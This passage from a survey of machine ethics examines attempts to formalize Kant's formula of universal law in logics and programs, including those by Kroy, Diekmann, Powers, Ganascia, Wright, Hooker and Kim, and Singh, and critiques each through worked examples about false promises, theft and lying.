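If it is permissible for Karli to do A, then it is permissible for every person to do A. Kroy expresses "permissible for" by substitution. If what a sentence says about Karli is permissible, it must still be permissible when her name is replaced with another person's.

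The objection to this formula is that it captures a golden rule instead of Kant's test, because it excludes only double standards. Suppose a programmer gives a machine the permission "anyone may make false promises." Karli may make them and so may everyone else, so Kroy's condition holds and the machine has no basis for rejecting the permission. The formula doesn't test whether promises would still work if everyone used it.

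Hintikka's semantics shows why. Suppose there are two people, Karli and Jan, and two ideal worlds. Only Karli makes a false promise in the first world, and only Jan does in the second. Each of them makes a false promise in some ideal world, so ∀x P A(x) is true, even though there is no ideal world in which they both do. Kroy's formula can therefore permit each person to do something even if there is no ideal world in which everyone does it.

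One could move the quantifier inside and require P A(k) → P ∀x A(x), so that if an act is permissible for Karli, it is permissible for everyone to do it at once. This is closer to universal practice, but it rules out too many acts. You may withdraw all your savings on April 15th, but there is probably no ideal world in which all depositors do so. Kant's formula avoids some of these cases because it applies to a maxim, which includes a purpose, whereas A in Kroy's formula is an act without a purpose attached.

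The formula is incomplete even as a golden rule. It has no operator for what Karli wills or consents to, so it lacks the part of Gensler's theorem that constrains her. It also does not reliably reverse the roles. If A(x) is "x makes Jan a false promise", replacing Karli with Jan permits Jan to make *herself* a false promise. To get the reversed case, where Jan deceives Karli, the two names must be exchanged throughout. Singh later ran Kroy's formula in a theorem prover, where it passed fewer tests than Singh's own version.

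### Theft in Diekmann's model

*Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie* (Diekmann, 2023) builds a model around that exchange of persons. Diekmann, who taught himself philosophy largely from Bertrand Russell's history of the subject and Wikipedia, wrote it in German as a personal project and an introduction to Isabelle/HOL. He presents the model as his own interpretation and says that it partly contradicts Kant. His main departure is to judge actions by their observable results, whereas Kant judges them by the will behind them.

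An *action* in this model is a pair of worlds, one before and one after. The pair doesn't include who acted or why. An *intention* is a function h that takes a person and a world and returns a new world, or returns nothing if the attempt fails. A failed attempt leaves the world as it was, so a failed theft is the same action as doing nothing, although the function still distinguishes them.

Diekmann does not allow an intention to depend on anyone's name. He takes the idea from John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it. For any two people p and q, let s be the operation that exchanges everything they have in the world. An intention is *well-formed* in a world w if, for all p and q,

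h(p, w) = s(h(q, s(w))).

The result must be the same whether p acts or p and q first swap places, q acts, and they swap back. Suppose Alice owns 5 and Bob owns 10. "Take 5 from Bob" fails this condition. If Alice does it, she ends with 10 and Bob with 5. If they first swap holdings, Bob takes 5 from himself, which changes nothing, and Alice still has 5 after they swap back. "Take 5 from whoever owns 10" passes, because after the swap Bob takes 5 from Alice, and swapping back again leaves Alice with 10 and Bob with 5. Diekmann found that if two people own 10 and the program picks the first on its list, the order of names decides who loses the money. In his final version, the theft therefore fails unless exactly one person owns that amount.

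A *maxim* is a yes-or-no function of a person and an action that gives "yes" if the change is acceptable from that person's point of view. It differs a good deal from Kant's maxims because it contains neither an act nor a purpose of the agent's. It is closer to a standard for judging outcomes, such as "my holdings must not shrink".

With these parts Diekmann defines a golden-rule check and then the imperative. An intention passes the check, relative to a maxim, if the result is acceptable to every person p whenever any person q carries the intention out. Four people give sixteen pairs to examine, and the program can go through them all. A maxim satisfies the imperative for an intention h in world w if

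(∃i: i can carry out h, and the result is acceptable to i) → (∀p ∀q: the result is acceptable to p when q carries out h).

In words, if the maxim approves the intention for even one person who could act on it, the maxim must approve that intention for everyone, both as agent and as the person affected. The full imperative requires this for all well-formed intentions. Diekmann therefore tests the maxim, using intentions as test cases.

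In the worked example, Alice owns 5, Bob 10, Carol −3 (she is in debt) and Eve nothing. The intention is to take 5 from whoever owns 10.

The first maxim is that one's own holdings must not shrink. When Alice steals from Bob, she goes from 5 to 10, which is acceptable to her, so the left side of the conditional is true. Bob goes from 10 to 5, which isn't acceptable to him, so the right side is false. The maxim fails, and the program lists the theft as undecided rather than forbidden, because there is no verdict common to thief and victim that could be turned into a law.

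If the maxim is instead "nobody's holdings may shrink", the result of the theft is unacceptable from everyone's point of view, because Bob loses 5 when anyone else steals from him. The left side of the conditional is false, so the conditional is true and the maxim passes. The theft fails the golden-rule check, and the program lists it as forbidden. If Bob attempted the theft, he would be stealing from himself, so the attempt would fail and nobody would lose anything. Without the words "can carry out h", this attempt would count as an acceptable theft, the left side would become true and the maxim would fail.

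With the maxim "total holdings must not shrink", the program allows every theft, because the sum is 12 before and after and the theft is therefore acceptable to everyone. Diekmann ran five such maxims on a short list of intentions. The column for doing nothing uses an intention that always fails.

| Maxim | Satisfies the imperative on the list | Create 5 for oneself | Steal 5 | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
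| My holdings must not shrink | no | allowed | undecided | allowed |
| My holdings must grow | no | undecided | undecided | forbidden |
| Nobody's holdings may shrink | yes | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| Total holdings must not shrink | yes | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Total holdings must grow | yes | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |

Three maxims satisfy the imperative, but they differ on theft and idleness. The condition thus rules out standards that favour whoever is acting, but it does not single out one of the impartial standards that remain. Diekmann prefers "nobody's holdings may shrink" and says that he personally rejects putting the collective above the individual, but the program does not prove that preference correct.

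Some maxims satisfy the imperative trivially. One that approves nothing does so because the left side is never true, and one that approves everything does so because the right side is always true. Diekmann says he has no non-trivial example that satisfies it for every intention. One of his test cases, the intention to halve your holdings if they are even and otherwise triple them and add one, shows how hard it would be to find one. Alice would go from 5 to 16 and Bob from 10 to 5, so even the maxim "nobody's holdings may shrink" approves the intention for her and rejects it for him. He considers this result sensible, since nobody should want a general law about such a mixed intention. When he splits a similarly mixed intention into a helpful half and a harmful half, the program allows the helpful half and forbids the harmful one.

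A more serious problem is that the first version of the model does not distinguish gifts from thefts. Holdings are integers and can be negative, so stealing 5 is the same operation as giving −5, and under the maxim "my holdings must not shrink" gifts come out as wrong as thefts. Diekmann fixes this by adding a list of the agreements each person accepts. If Alice and Bob have both agreed that 3 should pass from him to her, carrying out the agreement and stealing 3 both leave them with 8 and 7, but only carrying out the agreement uses it up. With the maxim "nobody's holdings shrink, or everyone affected has agreed", the program allows the agreed transfer and forbids the theft. The improvement comes from the richer description of the world and the new maxim, since the imperative is unchanged.

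Diekmann also proves that his golden-rule check can agree with a kind of utilitarianism. If each violation of a maxim counts as infinite suffering, an intention passes the check in all worlds exactly when every resulting action has a non-negative balance of happiness. Unlike in Hare's argument, nobody's gain can make up for another person's loss, because a single violation outweighs everything else. Diekmann concludes that his basic definitions rule out a strictly Kantian formalization.

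One of those definitions has a name that translates as "if everyone acts this way". It returns a *set* of actions, one for each person, and every action begins from the same initial world. Alice steals from Bob, then the program resets the world and Carol steals from Bob. They never all steal at once, so despite its name the definition expresses universal applicability. If one added Karli's false promise to the model, each borrower would face lenders who still trust promises, and each would get the money. The program could classify the promise as wrong because Jan loses by it, just as Bob loses by the theft, but it could never detect that the promise had stopped working.

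## Consistency checks with defeasible background knowledge

To detect what Diekmann's program missed, a machine needs rules that connect promises with trust. These rules are hard to write because they have exceptions. Lenders usually believe a borrower who promises to repay, but not a notorious swindler, though they may lend even to him if he leaves his car as security. Such rules are *defeasible*, meaning you rely on them until you learn something that overrides them.

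Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian machine*, considered what a machine would need to apply Kant's formula, but he built no program. He compared three views of how the formula works and found a difficulty in each. In the 2011 reprint, he calls these views mere consistency, commonsense practical reasoning and coherency.

### Powers's three versions

**Mere consistency.** The machine stores the maxim and a rule for universalizing it into a law. It computes the law, checks whether it contradicts itself, and classes the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. (An act could be classed as obligatory if the maxim of omitting it failed.) Karli's maxim passes because, without facts about lenders, nothing in her law contradicts itself. The check does reject the maxim of being the only person in the room with a ticket, since two people can't each be the only one, but nothing is wrong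 with that maxim. Powers had already warned in *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) that such a test might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims.

He suggested strengthening it with subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules. In ordinary logic, these rules can make the background knowledge inconsistent. Suppose the programmer adds "lenders believe every promise to repay" and "lenders never believe a promise they know to be unreliable". If the file also mentions a notorious swindler who promises to repay, the two rules contradict each other and the machine rejects every maxim. The programmer can write the exceptions into the first rule, but then the machine has to prove that no exception applies before it can use the rule.

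In commonsense practical reasoning, the machine stores default rules, which hold unless something blocks them, and computes what would normally happen if the maxim were a law. This reasoning is nonmonotonic, meaning that new information can remove an old conclusion. Singh later claimed that dyadic deontic logic meets Powers's demand for nonmonotonic reasoning. The difficulty is getting the default rules, which either a person must write by hand or another program must extract from text.

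To test a new maxim for coherency, the machine checks whether it fits with the maxims it has already accepted. Powers models this on belief revision, the study of how to add a belief to a set that contradicts it while giving up as little as possible. In the standard theory, the new belief is always accepted and old beliefs that conflict with it are dropped. This works for a weather report, but a machine that treated maxims this way would drop its maxim of honesty whenever someone proposed a lie.

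A Kantian machine would presumably reject the new maxim instead. It would then need a starting stock of maxims, which Powers sees as the problem. If the stock is empty, the machine can accept "make false promises when short of money" as its first maxim and then reject "never deceive a lender" because it conflicts with the first. Had the two arrived in the opposite order, the machine would have kept the rule against deceiving lenders and rejected the one allowing false promises, and coherence alone gives no reason to prefer either result.

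### A default theory of the false promise

Of the three, commonsense reasoning is the easiest to work through on paper. Raymond Reiter's default logic (1980), one of the systems Powers cites, writes a default as A : B / C. It means that if you have established A, and B is consistent with everything you conclude, you may conclude C. Five rules are enough for Karli and Jan:

1. p : b / b. If Karli promises to repay (p), and nothing rules out that Jan believes her (b), then Jan believes her.
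2. u → ¬b. If Jan knows that such promises are unreliable (u), she doesn't believe this one.
3. l → u. If everyone who is short of money makes false promises (l), Jan knows that they are unreliable.
4. b → m. If Jan believes Karli, Karli gets the money (m).
5. ¬b : ¬m / ¬m. If Jan doesn't believe Karli, and nothing shows that she pays anyway, Karli gets no money.

Rules 1 and 5 are defaults, while the others allow no exceptions.

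When p is the only fact, nothing contradicts b, so rule 1 gives b and rule 4 gives m. Karli's lie therefore works in the actual world. When l, the law that corresponds to her maxim, is added, rule 3 gives u and rule 2 gives ¬b, which blocks rule 1. The machine withdraws b and m, and rule 5 gives ¬m. On the practical reading, the maxim fails because the promise no longer gets Karli the money. The promise itself, p, is still among the facts. Adding l removed the conclusions b and m, whereas adding a fact never removes a conclusion in ordinary logic.

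Another fact can reverse the verdict. Suppose that every borrower leaves security worth more than the loan (s), and that s → m. Then m follows, and rule 5 no longer applies. A program that rejects the maxim only when it derives ¬m will now pass it, although Karli is still lying and Jan still doesn't believe her. The prediction about the money is reasonable, but the verdict is wrong because Karli gets the money through the security, not the promise. This is the same mistake as counting her promise a success when Jan pays out of pity. Defaults make lenders easier to describe, but they don't express the requirement that the agent achieve the goal "by doing A".

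Rule 2 is also too strict, since people do sometimes believe promises that they have every reason to distrust. A careful programmer might therefore make it a default as well:

2′. u : ¬b / ¬b.

Without the security, but with p and l still given as facts, the machine can proceed in two ways. It can apply rule 1 and conclude b and m, after which rule 2′ is blocked. Or it can apply rule 2′ and conclude ¬b, after which rule 1 is blocked and ¬m follows. Each route ends in an *extension*, a consistent set of conclusions to which no further rule applies. Karli gets her money in the first extension but not in the second.

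The two usual responses are *skeptical* reasoning, which accepts only what every extension contains, and *credulous* reasoning, which picks one extension and accepts all of it. Here, skeptical reasoning yields no conclusion about the money, so there is no failure to report, while the credulous verdict depends on which extension is picked. The programmer can also repair the theory by changing rule 1 to p : b ∧ ¬u / b, so that it applies only when nothing shows such promises to be unreliable. That leaves one extension, in which the maxim fails. The repair is sensible, but it gives knowledge of unreliability priority over the habit of trust, and the formula of universal law does not specify that priority.

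Default logic is also harder to automate. In ordinary first-order logic, a prover with enough time can find a proof of anything that follows from the axioms. Default logic lacks this guarantee, because applying a default requires a consistency check, and no procedure can carry out that check for every first-order theory. In practice, programmers usually use a finite list of people and acts, so that a machine can check every case.

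### Ganascia's programs about lying

Answer set programming is an efficient way to do this kind of reasoning. A programmer could write part of the theory above as

believed ← promise, not unreliable

unreliable ← law.

"Not x" means that the program cannot derive x, whereas ¬x means that x is false. The test for a set of conclusions deletes every rule that contains "not x" for some x in the set, removes the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules, and derives everything it can from what is left. If the result is exactly the original set, that set is an *answer set*. A program can have several answer sets or none. With promise as the only fact, {promise, believed} passes. If law is also a fact, that set fails and {promise, law, unreliable} passes.

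*Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007) uses this technique to compare three ethical systems on one case, in which a murderer asks you where your friend is hiding, and your friend will die if you tell the truth. Kant held that you must not lie even then, while the French writer Benjamin Constant thought you owe the truth only to someone who deserves it. A companion article, *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming* (Ganascia, 2007), describes the purpose as clarifying the assumptions behind each system and letting a solver derive the consequences.

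Ganascia's first program is Aristotelian and selects an action whose worst consequence is no worse than that of any alternative. When he told it that lying and murder are both bad but didn't rank them, half the answer sets contained the truth and half the lie. When he added that a lie is better than a murder, only the lie remained. He points out that nothing in the program justifies this ranking, and he presents Kant's ethics as an attempt to do without such rankings.

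The Kantian program drops all information about better and worse. As Ganascia describes it, it works like this:

- I adopt either truth or lying as my maxim for answering, but not both.
- Whatever I adopt, everyone may adopt.
- A person whose maxim is to lie is untrustworthy, and a person counts as trustworthy unless the program derives otherwise.
- There must be at least one trustworthy person.

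If I adopt lying, everyone else does too, so nobody is trustworthy and the last condition eliminates the answer set. The answer set in which I adopt truth survives, so the program concludes that I must tell the murderer the truth. Ganascia also added a rule that Peter lies whenever the truth would lead to a murder. The condition still holds, because only my own maxim spreads to everyone and so only Peter becomes untrustworthy.

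The rules as printed do not produce this result. The universalizing rule uses a different predicate name from the rest of the program, so it never applies the agent's maxim to anyone else. The rule for the "ideal world" is also inverted, and makes the world ideal when somebody is *not* trustworthy. Applied literally, these rules eliminate truth-telling and prescribe lying. Ganascia reports the opposite, so he presumably ran a correct version.

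Even with the rules corrected, the verdict is only partly Kantian. Ganascia's program excludes worlds without trust because a rule makes them unacceptable, not because the program derives that lies stop working. Hegel's question of why there must be trust at all applies to that rule.

The program also treats anyone who lies in one situation as untrustworthy in every situation. If trust depended on the situation, a law of lying to murderers would make only answers to murderers worthless. Other answers would be as credible as before, so the last condition would hold and lying would pass the test along with telling the truth. The strict verdict against lying therefore depends on the programmer's choice to make trust independent of the situation. Ganascia bases part of this choice on his reading of Kant. He takes speech to be a public act for Kant, so the Kantian "tell" has a speaker and a statement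 but no hearer. He takes speech to be communication between people for Constant, so that version of "tell" also has a hearer.

Ganascia's program for Constant's position has to represent the hearer, because its principle is to tell someone the truth unless that person doesn't deserve it. A person doesn't deserve the truth if the worst consequence of telling it is worse than a lie. With this principle, every answer set contains the lie, and Ganascia stresses that he did not have to state that a lie is better than denouncing a friend.

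That is true, but his rules reintroduce the values in another form. By default, they make murder worse than any other act and lying worse than any other act, so the program can derive both that murder is worse than a lie and that a lie is worse than murder. These two results cancelled out in the Aristotelian program, but Constant's rule checks only whether the murder is worse than the lie, so the tie disappears. Constant may well have wanted this, but the preference for the friend's life comes from how the rule is worded.

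### Exposing conflicts in the law

Constant's program settles a conflict between two duties without showing that the conflict existed. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright argues that a Kantian logic of law should instead expose such conflicts so that someone with authority can resolve them. The argument concerns Kant's philosophy of law, which deals with enforceable duties. These duties apply to outward conduct, so a machine can check them without knowing anyone's maxim. In an earlier thesis, *Rightful Machines* (2018), Wright criticizes Ganascia's model of lying for neglecting this distinction between law and ethics.

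Kant wrote that a collision of duties is inconceivable. If you had to do a and also had to omit a, you would have to do something impossible. Wright thinks this is false as a description of actual law. For example, one statute may require drivers to stop at stop signs and another may forbid stopping in front of military bases. The two conflict when a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base. On this view, Kant's claim is a demand that the law, as enforced, be made consistent.

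Standard deontic logic has an axiom that rules out conflicting obligations. Removing the axiom makes matters worse, because a single conflict, such as one created by a badly placed stop sign, then makes everything obligatory for everyone. From Op and O¬p, the usual rules give O(p ∧ ¬p), and since a contradiction implies any statement q, they then give Oq. Logicians have weakened the rules in several ways to prevent this. Wright objects that the weakened logics keep both obligations in force and only block further inferences from them, whereas the conflict ought to make someone revise the law.

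In Wright's main example, from the legal theorist Carlos Alchourrón, a minor has killed someone. One law requires punishing killers, and another forbids punishing minors. The obvious encoding is "punish killers unless they are minors" and "do not punish minors unless they are killers". Each exception then blocks the other rule, so the only answer set contains the facts of the case and no conclusion about punishment.

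Wright instead gives each rule its own marker to show that it has been qualified. The solver finds three answer sets. In the first, the rule about killers is qualified and the minor goes unpunished. In the second, the rule about minors is qualified and the minor is punished. In the third, both rules are qualified and the case is undecided. Wright adds a constraint requiring a ruling, which removes the third set. A skeptical reasoner would accept only the facts that both remaining sets share, but Wright holds that justice requires an answer, so the system must choose one of them.

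The same method handles a shooting in self-defence. One rule forbids murder, defined for the example as an intentional act that causes a person's death. Another permits force by someone under attack who has tried to retreat. The solver returns one answer set that forbids the shooting and one that permits it, and each lists the rule that was overridden. Criminal law settled this question long ago, so Wright writes self-defence into the murder rule as an explicit exception, leaving only the permission. The revised rule keeps its general marker, so a later case about insanity or necessity can qualify it again.

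This improves on a program that outputs only "lie", because anyone who disagrees with the result can see which duty was overridden. But the solver provides no basis for choosing between the two answer sets. A self-driving car that took whichever set came first would still be resolving the conflict by default, and less openly than Constant's program does. Wright says the choice belongs to legislatures and courts, which is plausible for statutes but doesn't help a machine that meets a new conflict in traffic.

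The method also doesn't carry over directly to Karli's two extensions, which contained no conflicting obligations, only conflicting predictions about whether Jan would believe her. Wright allows that reasoning about beliefs may not require a ruling in the same way, and in this case it clearly doesn't. A court can ensure that minors go unpunished by ruling that they do, but finding out whether lenders will see through a false promise when everyone makes one requires looking at how lenders behave.

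## Dividing the test between logic and observation

A programmer could have somebody investigate how lenders behave instead of writing rules about them into a program in advance. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, proposed a version of Kant's test that works this way. Their logic contains no facts about lenders or shops. They use it to turn an agent's reasons into a single statement about a world where everyone acts on those reasons, and the verdict depends on whether that statement is true. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, call the statement a *test proposition* and suggest that machine learning could help evaluate it.

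### Action plans

Hooker and Kim start from the idea that behaviour counts as action only if the agent has reasons for it. Physical causes explain every movement of a body, but the reasons that the agent takes to justify an action also explain it, even if they aren't good reasons. Every action therefore has the form "if these reasons hold, do A", which they call an *action plan*. The form suits machines, since programmers often write instructions as if-then rules. The agent whose plan they test is the human programmer, who has to be able to put the rule into the machine ethically.

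In their main example, someone sees watches on open display in a shop and steals one. The plan is

(C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a)) ⇒ₐ A(a),

where C₁(a) means that agent a would like to possess an item on display in a shop, C₂(a) that a can get away with stealing it, and A(a) that a will steal it. The arrow means that a regards the two conditions as justifying the theft.

Singh's triple has a separate place for the goal, but here the goal is one of the reasons. This helps with the case where Jan paid Karli out of pity. Karli's plan would include the reason "a false promise will get me the money". If Jan sees through the promise and pays anyway, that reason is false, so the plan doesn't count as having worked even though Karli has her money. The troublesome words "by doing A" are now inside a predicate that the logic doesn't analyse, so whoever judges whether the predicate holds has to understand what it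 is for a promise to get somebody money.

### The generalization principle

The principle rests on what Hooker and Kim call the universality of reason. Whether reasons justify an action cannot depend on who has them, so if you take C to justify A for yourself, you must take it to justify A for anyone to whom C applies. You must then be able to believe, rationally, that your reasons are consistent with all those people doing A. Kim and colleagues define a plan as generalizable if and only if

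◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) ).

The symbols read as follows.

- C(a) means "reasons C apply to a", and A(a) means "a does A". C may combine several reasons.
- C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) means "x takes reasons C to justify doing A".
- ∀x means "for every agent x", and ∧ means "and".
- P means "it is physically possible that".
- ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that", or in other words "rationality does not require a to deny that".

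The diamond therefore concerns belief here, whereas in ordinary modal logic it expresses possibility. In words, the whole formula is "a can rationally believe that it is physically possible that everyone takes reasons C to justify doing A, that these reasons apply to a, and that a does A."

The clause about everyone strictly describes what people regard as justified, not what they do. Hooker and Kim connect the two by defining a plan so that anyone who takes reasons as sufficient has decided to act whenever those reasons apply.

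For the watch, the derivation takes four steps.

1. Replace the agent in the plan with a variable and generalize: ∀x (C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)). Everyone who wants an item on display and can get away with stealing it steals it.
2. Add that the agent's own reasons still hold and that the agent acts on them: C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A(a).
3. Put ◇ₐ P in front of the whole. The test proposition is ◇ₐ P( ∀x (C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A(a) ).
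4. Find out whether it is true. If everyone stole under these conditions, shops would install security, and a could no longer get away with it. C₂(a) would be false, so a cannot rationally believe that all the parts hold together. The test proposition is false and the plan is unethical.

The first three steps are substitution and require no knowledge of shops. Only the fourth requires evidence, which Kim and colleagues suggest collecting by asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft.

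The verdict depends on the second step. Once every shop has locked its watches away, people may still plan to steal whenever they can get away with it, but nobody has the opportunity. This world is coherent, so the plan fails only because the formula also requires a's reasons to hold there.

In a second example, an ambulance uses its siren and lights whenever they would get it to its destination sooner. The test proposition is that agent a can rationally believe sirens would still speed up ambulances if all of them used sirens on every trip, emergency or not. If observation shows that most drivers would start to ignore the sirens, the plan fails.

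Passing the test doesn't make a plan ethical, because generalizability is only a necessary condition. Two other principles require that the agent can rationally believe that the action produces at least as much total expected utility as any ethical alternative, and that it does not conflict with other people's ethical action plans without their informed consent. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) add that even the three conditions together may not be sufficient.

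### No "ought" from facts alone

The division of labour is meant to avoid deriving an "ought" from an "is". Few people are honest, but it doesn't follow that dishonesty is ethical. Kim and colleagues think that machines which learn their values from human behaviour risk making this mistake. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon repeated their racism. They don't want machines to learn ethics from experts either. Hooker and Kim wrote their paper partly to oppose the approach of Susan and Michael Anderson, whose system generalized from ethicists' judgements about cases such as whether to report a patient who refuses medication. Hooker and Kim reply that professional ethicists' intuitions are not noticeably more reliable than anyone else's.

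Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, state the rule more exactly: if a conclusion is normative and its premises fully ground it, at least one premise is normative. The grounding condition excludes counterexamples made by attaching an ethical claim with "or". For example, "few people tell the truth" validly implies "not everyone tells the truth, or deception is ethical", because a true statement stays true when you add "or" and any other statement. But the premise doesn't support the claim that deception is ethical.

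The argument against the thief obeys this rule:

- If the test proposition for a plan is false, it is wrong to act on the plan.
- The test proposition for stealing the watch is false.
- So it is wrong to steal the watch.

The first premise is normative and comes from ethical theory, while the second is meant to be factual. The argument therefore doesn't derive an "ought" from facts alone, and the division works to that extent.

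The first premise is the same for every plan, so when one plan passes and another fails, the difference has to come from the wording of the plans and from the facts. The test therefore relies mostly on observation to tell right from wrong, and it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Bradley's objection about charity applies here too, because the formula doesn't distinguish a reason that lapses because the plan succeeded, leaving nobody poor, from one that lapses because the plan stopped working. This makes the permissibility of charity depend on a forecast of whether universal giving would end poverty, which is surely irrelevant to whether you may give.

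Local custom can also re-enter the test as a fact. Kim and colleagues discuss drivers who push into moving traffic without waiting for a gap. Where people consider this acceptable, they make room, so the plan is generalizable because it is "already generalized". Kim and colleagues stress that popular opinion enters here only as evidence about how traffic flows. That seems right for driving, but bribery can pass in the same way. In a town where everyone who wants a permit bribes the clerk and gets the permit, the plan "I want a permit and a bribe will get me one, so I will pay" is already general, and the reasons still hold. The plan therefore passes the generalization principle, and any objection has to come from the other two principles.

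These two cases have one advantage over the watch because their universalized worlds already exist and can be observed. Nobody has observed a world in which everyone steals whenever they can get away with it. Shop owners can report what they expect to do, but the forecast also depends on what one holds fixed. The owners and their security guards belong to "everyone", so they might steal too, and nobody knows whether anyone would still run a shop. Neither the formula nor the survey determines how far to follow these consequences.

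The 2018 paper suggests polling people on whether a thief could get away with it if everyone stole, as "a first approximation of rational belief", while admitting that common opinions can be irrational. It also warns that people who dislike an outcome judge the behaviour that led to it more harshly. Similarly, poll respondents who disapprove of theft may well be more inclined to predict that it would stop working, and their moral opinions would then enter the system as facts.

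McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, doubts that a machine could evaluate test propositions at all, because it would need more than pattern recognition. It would need some conception of rationality and enough imagination to picture a world where everyone shares the same plan. Language models have weakened the point about imagination, since they can describe such a world on request. The point about rationality is harder to dismiss, because whether survey answers make a belief rational depends on a standard for weighing evidence, which another survey can't supply. That standard is a norm of belief rather than a moral norm, so the rule about "is" and "ought" still holds, but the second premise of the argument does not rest on observation alone.

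### Finding the agent's real reasons

The thief could try to escape the test by adding details to his reasons. Hooker and Kim therefore impose three requirements. The reasons must be jointly sufficient, so that the agent has decided to act whenever they all apply. Each reason must be necessary, so that without it the agent would not necessarily act. And the plan must be *maximal*, meaning as general as it can be while still describing the agent's reasoning. The thief's plan refers to an item in a shop rather than a watch because it makes no difference to him that the item is a watch.

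They illustrate maximality with an ambulance driver who uses his siren without an emergency because he is late for an appointment with his boss, traffic is heavy, and he can get away with it. As stated, the plan passes because ambulance drivers are rarely late for their bosses in heavy traffic, so he could still get away with it if all of them did the same. But if he would also use the siren when late to collect his children from day care, his real reasons are that it is important to be on time, that he will be late without the siren, and that he can get away with it. If every ambulance driver acted on those reasons, the city would crack down, so the broader plan fails.

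In symbols, if C ⇒ A is an action plan, and C′ implies C but C does not imply C′, then C′ ⇒ A is not an action plan. This rules out the narrow plan once we know that the driver has the broad one, but it doesn't tell us whether he has the broad one. To find out, somebody must ask him what he would do on the way to day care and believe his answer. A driver who sincerely cares about punctuality only when his boss is waiting does have the narrow plan, and it passes the test, although he misuses the siren that day just as much as a driver with the broad plan.

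Hooker and Kim have people identify maximal plans, yet they claim to have removed any reliance on moral intuition and to need human judgement only in matters of fact. What a driver would do on another day is arguably a matter of fact, but how to describe what he is doing is less clearly one. Olson gives the example of Karli murdering Jan under the description "Karli destroys a collection of cells", which is true and might well pass the test. Olson cites Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill and concedes that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement. The same is true of action plans, because anyone who uses a predicate such as "a will steal the item" has already decided who owns what.

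### When the prediction is uncertain

The formula is much more lenient than the example of the watch suggests. Let S be the statement that everyone has the thief's plan, his reasons still hold and he steals. Kim and colleagues use □ₐ for "rationality requires a to believe that", so ◇ₐ is the same as ¬□ₐ¬. The test proposition ◇ₐP(S) is therefore false exactly when

□ₐ ¬P(S).

The theft fails the test only if rationality requires the thief to believe that S is physically impossible. Shops would probably install cameras, but no law of physics compels them to, and no survey could show that one does, so on a literal reading the theft passes.

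The authors reach the opposite verdict by treating a predictable reaction as the only possible one. They do not do this in their example for the principle about other people's plans, in which a driver must choose whether to brake for a pedestrian while another car follows closely. Braking passes because the driver can rationally believe that a stop without a collision is possible, "even if this is improbable". By that standard, the thief can also rationally believe that the shop might leave its watches in the open.

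One could replace P with a probability, as Forschler recommended after considering cosmic rays. Suppose the survey suggests a 30 per cent chance that shops would stay unguarded if everyone stole. The theft passes if the minimum chance required is 20 per cent and fails if it is 50. Choosing that minimum requires a moral judgment about how bad it is to permit a theft compared with forbidding something innocent, which cannot be derived from the logic or the survey.

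Even with a threshold, ◇ₐ allows agent a to rationally believe the more convenient of two forecasts, one above the threshold and one below, if the evidence reasonably supports both. Skeptical reasoning in default logic is lenient in the same way. This leniency may be tolerable for a person with a watch within reach, but when the agent is designing software that will run in thousands of cars, it seems that doubt should count against the agent.

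### What a program could do

Neither Hooker and Kim nor Kim and colleagues built a system. The 2021 paper defines no deductive rules or formal semantics and states that it merely borrows logical notation. A theorem prover cannot be used on its formulas because nobody has specified what follows from a statement containing ⇒ₐ, or how ◇ₐ and P interact.

In the architecture the papers outline, the machine would make ethically relevant decisions using if-then rules, and neural networks would supply some of the conditions, such as whether a pedestrian is in the road. A separate program could generate a test proposition for each rule, and machine learning would help decide whether it is true. Generating the propositions would be simple for the generalization principle, because this only means filling in a template. McDonald notes that engineering the rest would take far more work than the papers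 contain, and that the principle covers only Kant's contradiction in conception, so a plan to ignore people in need would pass it.

As a next step, Hooker and Kim propose an "ethical blocks world", a simplified setting in which every agent has precisely defined action plans and a program can compute the verdicts. But the programmer would also decide how the shopkeepers respond to theft, and so would again be supplying the facts that were supposed to come from observation.

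## The formula of universal law in a theorem prover

Unlike Hooker and Kim, Singh worked in a logic that a theorem prover can use. She added Kant's formula of universal law to a deontic logic that other researchers had already built into Isabelle/HOL. In 2018 Lindner and Bentzen formalized a different version of Kant's principle, the formula of humanity, and remarked that formalizing the formula of universal law was in effect still an open problem. Olson names Singh's paper as the one exception to this.

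### Duties that arise from a breach

José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed Singh's base logic for duties that arise when somebody breaks another duty. The standard example, from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, has four parts:

1. A man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

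Standard deontic logic derives a contradiction from these statements, although they seem compatible. If g stands for "he goes" and t for "he tells them", then Og and O(g → t) give Ot, while the last two statements give O¬t. Ot and O¬t cannot both hold in standard deontic logic.

Carmo and Jones make obligations depend on a *context*, which is a set of possible worlds. A proposition is also a set of worlds, namely those in which it is true. A function called ob takes a context and returns the propositions that are obligatory in it, and O{A|B} is true when A is among the propositions that ob returns for B. Five conditions restrict ob:

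- *Possibility.* Nothing impossible is obligatory.
- *Relevance.* Whether a proposition is obligatory in a context depends only on the worlds in that context.
- *Combination.* If several propositions are obligatory in a context and can all be true there together, their conjunction is obligatory too.
- *Widening.* If A is obligatory in context B, then in any wider context it is obligatory that either B is false or A is true.
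- *Persistence.* An obligation remains in force in any narrower context where it can still be met.

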